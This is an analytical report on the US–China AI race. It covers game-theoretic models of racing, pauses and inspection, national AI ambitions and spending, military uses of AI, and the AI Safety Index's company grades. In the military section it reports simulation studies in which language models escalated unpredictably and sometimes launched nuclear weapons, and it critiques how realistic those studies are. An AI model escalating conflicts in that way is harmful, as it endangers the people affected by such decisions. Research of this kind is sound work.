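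The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to race at that speed. The model calculates how much a common rule would lower the risk if the example were right. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

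The 69-month figure also depends on the questionable assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do. That would mean growth of nearly 3,000 times over the period, and investors might not pay for it if the models were barely improving.

Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less. If only one company adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Gan also doesn't expect the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

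The point about uncounted danger readily applies to countries, because protection from catastrophe is a public good for them too. But the size of the prize can't be carried over from companies, because military or political dominance could matter more to a government than market leadership does to a company. The results are sensitive to this. The risk rises from 75 to 81 percent if early arrival counts for twice as much in the contest, and falls to 49 percent if it counts for half as much. Reducing the number of racers from three to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent.

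The race would also slow if every company published its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each company's research would move all three forward together, and that company would bear all the danger its research adds. The companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

Gan names three ways real publication falls short of this ideal. Companies may publish late, which gives them a head start, they may keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. That omission is serious for any national policy, because a foreign developer could use the published research without publishing its own. Releasing open-weight models is also a poor substitute for publishing research, because a company can release a finished model and keep the research for the next one private.

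### A leader that slows while a follower keeps going

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts foreign rivals back in. There are now two countries, a leader and a follower, and the follower advances in two ways:

follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. In the main scenario δ is 10.6 percent, and the follower starts six months behind. Its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace for the same capability and date, so it gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion.

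Suppose the leader halts. The follower keeps gaining, but as the gap closes there is less left to learn, and it has to rely more and more on its own slow research. It needs 12 months to make up the six-month lag. A simplified version, in which the follower's own research has a constant speed, shows where the extra time comes from. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, then

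catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

When diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, u is 3.9 and the ratio is 2. The ratio is close to 1 when diffusion supplies almost nothing, so a six-month lag lasts about six months. A leader whose rival depends heavily on copying can therefore pause for longer than the lag suggests.

Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards from them to get the 81 percent, so the 81 percent is not evidence of how much Chinese developers, or any others, actually learn from the leader.

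The follower can also cause the catastrophe, and it accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate. When both countries race at full speed, the global risk is 80 percent, with 67 percentage points coming from the leader and 13 from the follower. The leader contributes more, even though it is the more careful country, because it reaches dangerous capabilities first.

The risk under other policies depends heavily on what happens when one country reaches the final milestone. In the main version of the model, this ends the danger in both countries, perhaps because the first country uses its AI to defend against the other's. In the alternative version, the other country continues until it reaches the milestone too.

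| Policy | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Leader's researchers must use older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader spends 5% of computing power on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 94% |
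| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% | 79% |

Leaving the follower out of the calculation, the risk cap reduces the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the older-models rule reduces it to 68 percent. But when the follower is racing, the cap raises global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the older-models rule raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, and two countries run very dangerous systems at once. A pause at the start, or a slower pace throughout, avoids much of this.

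That result would be a strong argument against some domestic safety rules, but it holds only in the middle column. If both countries carry on until they finish, the risk cap makes almost no difference and the older-models rule slightly reduces the risk. Anyone who uses the result to oppose regulation therefore has to assume that winning the race would make the loser's AI harmless, which Gan calls "a substantive termination assumption, not a result of the model".

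The same assumption explains the gap between 7 and 79 percent in the last row. In both versions, the two countries behave identically, keep the same agreement and learn the same amount about safety. But in one version the follower's less careful programme stops being a threat when the leader finishes, while in the other its most dangerous months are still to come.

If the danger does continue, the follower's safety practice matters much more. With a 12-month pause by the leader, the risk falls from 94 percent to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 47 percent if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. These figures support Rendall and colleagues' proposal to give safety research away.

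### Why a mutual pause needs monitoring

If a joint pause is so much safer, it may seem odd that countries would need any persuading. Gan uses a small game to explain why they might. Each country either pauses or advances, and its payoff depends on what the other does:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The numbers are calculated from assumed payoffs and risks. A country values its survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4, so an equal share of control is worth 2. Advancing lowers its payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A country in a joint pause therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while one that secretly advances during the pause and takes sole control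 gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. If both advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that pauses while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival doesn't advance, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if neither advanced.

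Monitoring can change the outcome. If a country discovers a secret advance in time, it can resume its own programme, and both then get 1.0. It has a reason to do so, because waiting would leave it with 0.6. If p is the chance of timely discovery, a country that cheats can expect

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

which equals the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when p is about 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every violation to remove the incentive to cheat. They would still miss about two violations in three if a country cheated anyway, which may not reassure a government that worries about mistakes or reckless leaders.

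Inspectors have to discover a secret programme before the follower catches up, and the time they have to do so shrinks during the pause. The agreement stops capability research but not the growth of computing power, so both countries keep installing chips. A secret programme that starts in the second year has much more hardware than one that starts on the first day, so it closes the same gap faster. Inspectors therefore have to work harder to find a violation in time, even though the leader's visible advantage stays the same.

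| Months into the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0 and keeping the agreement has a payoff of 2.5, so neither country would spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. The cost passes that limit after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement from the start. If the countries also do equal amounts of safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause by the United States and China. The calculation suggests that such a pause would also need much cheaper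 monitoring or a limit on new chips.

Rivals have less time when they are more evenly matched. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. At the original monitoring cost, the two countries could not begin a pause.

The 18.9-month date deserves little confidence. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the risks in the game are milder than those in the rest of the model, where a race carries an 80 percent risk and a 36-month joint pause 2.3 percent. If the game used those figures, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond to a violation would not be credible. The agreement would hold only between about month 6 and month 10. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and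 leaves out the military secrets that inspections might expose. The explanation for why the window shrinks is more reliable than the estimate of its length, because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow and on more computing power speeding up a secret programme.

### Whether self-interest leads to a moratorium or a rush

Gan's game assumes that a successful secret advance is worth more than a joint pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, question whether this holds for superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but with no risk of losing control, while one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The main variable, C, is how bad losing control would be relative to how good a safe win would be, so a value of 5 means it would be five times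 as bad.

For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the modellers' lower setting for technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other does, but races if the other races. The outcome depends on trust.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state does best by pausing even if its rival races.

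If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 percent, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that believed in a substantial risk of human extinction might put C well above both, and pausing would then be in its own interest.

When the states are unequal, the formulas can make it best for the leader to pause and for the follower to race. This happens, for example, if C is 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of races in which both sides took the same precautions. The follower would then win about 38 percent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe would be nearly 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. Restraint by the leader alone lowers the risk here, unlike the late slowdowns in Gan's model, partly because the danger from the follower doesn't grow while the leader waits.

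Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards restraint because they increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any government has started to value avoiding catastrophe above winning. One of their other examples, President Biden's executive order, is no longer in force. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. They derive the 15 percent figure loosely from surveys of AI researchers, who were not asked about this kind of race.

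A leader may also be able to bargain for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, with no outside enforcer needed. But when technological dominance is very valuable, the deal works only for some sizes of the technological gap between the rivals.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models racers who copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best move. In a short race where cutting corners makes development 50 percent faster, the racers as a group do better by taking the risk if carelessness leads to a serious setback less than 33 percent of the time. Above 78 percent, caution spreads without safety rules. Rules are needed only between those two thresholds, where everyone would be better off being careful but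 careless racers win and others imitate them. The model is reasonable for setbacks that society survives, but it fits extinction badly because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

The bleakest conclusion comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are about to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so takes the whole prize, V. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, both states suffer ruin, at a cost of D each. The payoffs are

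first state: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second state: −(1 − π)D

The ruin term appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. The state goes first whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the ruin would be. Suppose V is 4, I is 1, D is 10 and π is one half. Going first gives 2 − 5 − 1 = −4 and going second gives −5, so each state rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss from doing so. V would have to reach 12 for deployment to break even. If D were 100, the payoffs would be −49 and −50, and going first would still be better by 1.

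The comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys and both get 0, which is far better than −4. Tan excludes this outcome by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. Without that assumption, the choice depends on whether each state trusts the other not to deploy, much as it does in the middle range of Roussel's model. Tan and Roussel therefore disagree mostly about whether a government can still expect its rival to stop. The size of the catastrophe affects the choice only if the government can expect this, and a larger catastrophe is then a stronger reason for restraint.

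In Tan's model, beliefs about national practice directly affect a state's decision to deploy. If a state thinks its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, it has an extra incentive to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. In the example, a state that puts its own chance of success at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent has an extra incentive of 10 × 0.1 = 1. That covers the cost of deployment, so the state would go first for a prize of any size. If the belief is correct and somebody is certain to deploy, the world is better off if the safer state wins. But both states can believe they are the safer one, and each then deploys earlier, leaving less time for the safety research that was meant to justify going first.

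## What AI developers in each country are trying to build

How hard rivals race depends on how much each wants to win and what each thinks the other wants. Speeches, national plans and budgets suggest that leading companies in both the United States and China want to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and that the American companies have far more money to spend on it. Both governments talk more about spreading AI through the economy than about building AI that capable.

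### American companies and the federal plan

American frontier companies expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and each generation speeds up work on the next. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls this their dominant working theory. In January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI could do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, aims to have AI in 2028 that can build its next generation unaided.

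Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it was edging closer to AI that can improve itself. It has asked for "the option" of a temporary worldwide pause, because it thinks self-improving systems would be harder to control. Some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

The federal government has different goals. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", then proposes to remove regulations, speed up data center construction and buy more AI for government, especially for the military. It does not make AGI the goal of that race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant a world running on American technology. In 2024, a congressional commission had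 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which would have been much closer to a state race, but the plan did not adopt it.

### China's policy of spreading AI, and the companies that want more

China's main AI policy is "AI Plus", which the country's cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. The policy aims to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. One goal for 2027 is for more than 70 percent of the economy's target sectors to use AI agents and smart devices. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

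China's national plan for 2026 to 2030 adds a sentence about exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Chinese officials had used the same term for years, and it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as existing models that can do many different tasks. Qian argues that this milder meaning no longer fits, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. But the plan's executive summary omits the sentence, and "explore" is a weak verb for a national priority.

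Several Chinese companies are much less cautious. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also names AGI as its aim. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), considers self-improvement a critical route to AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

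DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has invested his own money in pursuing AGI. He contributed nearly half of the $7 billion that the company raised in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026. A transcript of a meeting he held with investors in May leaked two months later and seemed to confirm his commitment to AGI. Bloomberg's report in Fortune (2026) said it had not verified the transcript, but its sources said that Liang's frustration over online accounts of his comments had helped to stall a second round. A source also told the South China Morning Post that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors, so the claim that he is pursuing it is fairly well supported even if the transcript's wording is wrong.

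Many Chinese scientists also have a different idea of how to get there. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes a loop in which developers build a model that understands images and language, teach it to predict how the physical world responds to actions, give it a body, and train it again on the results of its actions. Andrew Yao, a scientist who signed the joint safety statements, also thinks AI needs robots to understand the physical world. This loop would probably be slower than one made entirely of software, because robots can't repeat physical tasks as quickly as software can repeat digital ones. But there is no consensus in China. Qian found that DeepSeek shows little interest in robots and that Zhipu itself treats AI that writes software as central.

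### Where the money and computing power go

Chinese and US AI developers differ much more in spending than in ambition. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* gives the investment firm Capital Group's estimates of how much large technology companies spend on equipment and buildings. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* adds the International Energy Agency's figures for data-center capacity.

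| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 |
| Capital spending, 2026 (forecast) | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 |
| Data-center capacity, end of 2025 | 52 gigawatts | 28 gigawatts | 1.9 |

Other estimates differ because they count different things. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese companies did in 2025, according to the Bank of Finland's BOFIT review *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026). The capacity ratio is probably smaller because it covers data centers of every kind, including those that store photographs and process payments.

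These figures are a poor measure of how strongly developers want to build AGI. Companies can use the same data center to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and they rarely publish the split. Chinese spending also depends on what companies can buy. BOFIT attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency to export restrictions and tighter access to finance, so these developers might spend far more without those constraints.

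Chinese spending is also growing slightly faster. Late in 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026. By May, Bloomberg reported in *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion on its own. Because the outlook changed this much within half a year, low Chinese spending should not be treated as proof of low ambition.

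### Europe, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India and the Gulf

Most other governments want some AI capacity of their own and do not claim to be racing for superintelligence. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) set out to raise €20 billion for up to five very large data centers where European developers could train frontier models. The United Kingdom's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) recommended a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030. Google DeepMind pursues AGI in the UK, but with its American parent's computing budget.

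South Korea has the most direct plan to catch up. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build domestic models, aiming for 95 percent of the performance of the best foreign ones. India's AI mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, subsidises computing power for researchers and start-ups and supports models for Indian languages. Its budget is about $1.25 billion over five years. The large American technology companies together spend that much in about 14 hours at their 2026 rate.

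The Gulf states matter more as hosts of data centers than as developers of AI. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates and American partners announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI agreed to use part of it. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, with similar ambitions. If an American company trains a model in Abu Dhabi, the company's safety practices probably matter more than the host's, although the host government would control the building and could influence who uses the computers in it.

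### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the fullest case that China's government has joined the race. It traces the goal of general intelligence from a 2017 national plan to the AI Plus initiative. Two national ministries and the city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and the city published measures in 2023 to find new routes to AGI. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to seize the initiative in AI. The article concludes that breakthroughs and wide deployment are two parts of one strategy, so officials' enthusiasm for using AI in factories and hospitals does not show that they are indifferent to AGI.

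The logic is sound, but several of the documents don't support the conclusion. A June 2025 instruction from the industry ministry concerned general-purpose models for manufacturing. A competition in Inner Mongolia had "general artificial intelligence" in its title but invited entrants to develop applications. AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. The wording of the 2026 plan is better evidence, as is a briefing on AI that Zheng Nanning, a professor who works on AGI, gave at Xi's Politburo session.

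The sceptics point to steps the Chinese government has not taken. Transformer found no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would need to do. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*).

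Some of this evidence is weakening. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, the kind of control that sceptics say is missing. But Chinese developers at the conference said the government had not pressed them to stop releasing open models. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasted Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. A 2026 article in the same magazine argued that strong new models from Moonshot and Zhipu had surprised people who had read Beijing's focus on deployment as a lack of interest in frontier AI.

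Qian thinks both sides pay too much attention to terminology. In 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new model designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. American developers would describe both developments as steps towards recursive self-improvement. Neither organisation used the term, and the institute presented its research as a contribution to AI Plus.

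Counting how often each country's documents mention AGI would exaggerate the difference between China and the United States. Chinese scientists have a reason to describe ambitious research in the language of official policy, to justify it to the state, while American founders have a reason to talk up AGI to investors. Chinese founders have that reason too. Zhang Peng, for example, described his loop shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public.

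Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), believes Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people think but see themselves as fast followers. Although he calls himself an outlier, his description fits the evidence better than either extreme. Several Chinese companies want AGI and have begun to automate their research, but there is little sign that the Chinese state is directing a sprint to superintelligence.

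That judgment could be wrong if there is a secret programme, since published plans would not mention it. The same is true of the United States. Outsiders would have to look for indirect signs, such as unexplained purchases of chips and electricity or well-known researchers who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were building an atomic bomb after noticing that their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. A similar silence would be harder to interpret now, because AI companies already keep much of their research private for commercial reasons.

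### How the race claim took hold in Washington

In 2017 China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans began to worry about losing an AI race. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official who looked into the claim decided that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

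Defence companies made the same argument for military spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both warned of China's progress, won large contracts during this period. The threat from China was probably only one of several reasons for the increase.

Some of the people who took up the claim had worried about dangerous AI in general. In The Cairo Review, Triolo describes how an early interest in keeping computing power from anyone who might misuse it narrowed around 2021 and 2022 to keeping it from China. Officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whichever country had it first would gain a lasting advantage. They restricted chip exports because of these beliefs. Transformer names Tarun Chhabra among the people behind the restrictions.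 By December 2025 he was Anthropic's head of national security, and he told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) that access to chips was the most important thing the United States could control.

The Trump administration continued to describe AI development as a race with China, but used this to justify loosening regulation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones, in January 2025, Sacks cited it as proof that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the administration's AI plan, to support requests that included looser copyright rules and faster data center construction. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for a website telling Californians that a bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead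 on AI".

Companies have used the idea of an AI race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that the United States can win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. An idea this useful would have spread in Washington whether or not it was true, so its popularity there is not evidence of whether Beijing is racing.

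Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also financed two of the research organisations that shaped the Biden policy. But much of Transformer's account rests on public testimony, advertisements and contracts that other people can check.

The claim may also have made Chinese developers less cautious. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the 2025 AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is only one remark, but it fits the warning by Rendall and colleagues that talk of a race could start one.

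### How priorities change the risk

Automated AI research is risky partly because it leaves less time for safety work. Suppose thorough testing of a new model takes three months and a new generation arrives every year, so testers finish long before the next one. If automation shortened the interval to two months, developers would have to release models before the tests were complete, or use half-tested models to design their successors. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that unrestrained AI progress could compress a century of technological change into a decade. At that pace, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after 20 years' worth of change.

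AI might speed up safety research as well. Developers can run a test to check whether a new training method makes a model better at coding, but it is much harder to check whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tried. If automation helps most where results are easy to measure, capability research will gain more from it than safety research will.

Wide deployment creates risk by exposing more systems to failure and misuse. China's data agency reported that people were using about 140 trillion tokens a day from Chinese models in March 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. If an average request used 1,000 tokens and one request in a billion caused a dangerous error (both numbers are invented), such errors would have happened once every ten days in early 2024 and 140 times a day by March 2026.

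Nearly all of these errors would do limited harm. A catastrophe would need many systems to fail together, or one to fail while controlling something vital. Systems are more likely to fail together if thousands of companies build on the same few open models and inherit the same flaw. China Books Review's *Before parity* adds that Chinese platforms built to allow government surveillance could give attackers with capable AI an unusually large target.

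The two countries' priorities overlap too much to assign each of these risks to one country. The American plan also calls for rapid adoption, and Chinese companies are also automating research. The larger difference may be that Chinese companies, according to Chorzempa, think they can borrow American work on controlling and securing AI. If American companies don't solve the safety problems and share the solutions in time, a company that was relying on that work could reach dangerous capabilities having done little safety research of its own.

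### Military priorities

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets. The American military's Maven system, which uses software from Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence to suggest targets to officers. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Chhabra warns that China's policy of military-civil fusion channels commercial AI into its armed forces, but Triolo says the companies that build China's most advanced models have little or no connection to the military. Published sources can't settle this, because neither country discloses most of its military contracts.

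American developers do not always share the military's priorities. In early 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models.

Both countries are also developing weapons that can act with little human direction. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years, to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Countries have been discussing limits on such weapons at the UN for 13 years. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules and allowed two years for the work, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

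Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no inspections and does not bind other nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think that weaker states losing ground to a rival might be tempted to do the same. The statement also allows AI in early-warning systems, so a president could formally keep control of the decision but have only ten minutes to respond to a false alarm.

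Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. This is broader than the 2024 statement, but China's brief official record of the meeting adds little detail.

Researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms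 and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games.

These results are a good reason not to put a chatbot in charge of a nuclear arsenal, but they are weak evidence about the systems now in use. The models had only the information in the text, and they may have treated the crisis as a story in which something dramatic should happen. The researchers also gave them authority that no government is known to have given an AI system. A realistic test would have officers use their existing software under their real rules, and measure whether its advice changes their decisions. Both experiments used only models from American companies, so they cannot show whether Chinese models would be more or less dangerous in the same role.

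## How published safety practices compare between countries

The danger from a developer's models also depends on its safety practices. Outsiders know about these mostly from what companies publish and what the law requires. American companies publish much more about safety than Chinese companies do, but American companies also differ greatly from one another.

### What can be compared on paper

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it has safeguards that block such requests. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, covering its abilities, safety tests and test results. Readers can check the system card against the framework. If a company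 promises biological tests in its framework but reports none in the system card, it has probably broken its own rule.

Researchers can also compare whether outside experts tested a model before its release, who paid them and how much access they had. Researchers can look for commitments to report serious incidents to the government and rules that protect employees who raise the alarm about a danger. Laws can make any of these practices compulsory, which matters because a company can drop a voluntary rule when it becomes inconvenient.

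### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026; summer edition, published in July) is the broadest comparison of companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. They relied mainly on public documents, but also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains that matched their expertise, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

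| Company | Country | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ or C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Zhipu | China | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
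| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

OpenAI has two grades because the Index's text and its results table disagree.

The clearest national difference is in safety frameworks. All five American companies had published one by June 2026, and none of the other four had. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy.

Even the leading companies did badly by the experts' standards. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial on its current flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff were already using the model widely, so any danger from this internal use had gone largely unexamined. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds,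 and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The top three were already well ahead in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Of the four companies that had a D then, Meta has since improved, while Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. Some of this movement may come from changes in the method, because the summer edition has one new expert and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

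The Index has some weaknesses that matter for comparing countries. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell secretive companies from careless ones. One indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that did. Another gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a cause the institute campaigns for. These are two of the 37 indicators, so they probably didn't change the ranking much. Only one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, works in China.

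### Variation within and between countries

Judging roughly from the scores, the individual company seems to matter more than its nationality. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of 1.04. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread almost twice as large. xAI, an American company, scored below two of the Chinese companies, Zhipu and Alibaba.

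A standard way to compare the two kinds of difference is to take each company's distance from the overall average, square it and add up the results. For these eight companies the total is 4.72, which splits into two parts:

4.72 = 2.04 (between the country averages) + 2.68 (between companies in the same country)

Nationality therefore accounts for 43 percent of the variation, and differences between companies in the same country account for the other 57 percent. Counting Google DeepMind as British would change the gap only slightly, to 0.99.

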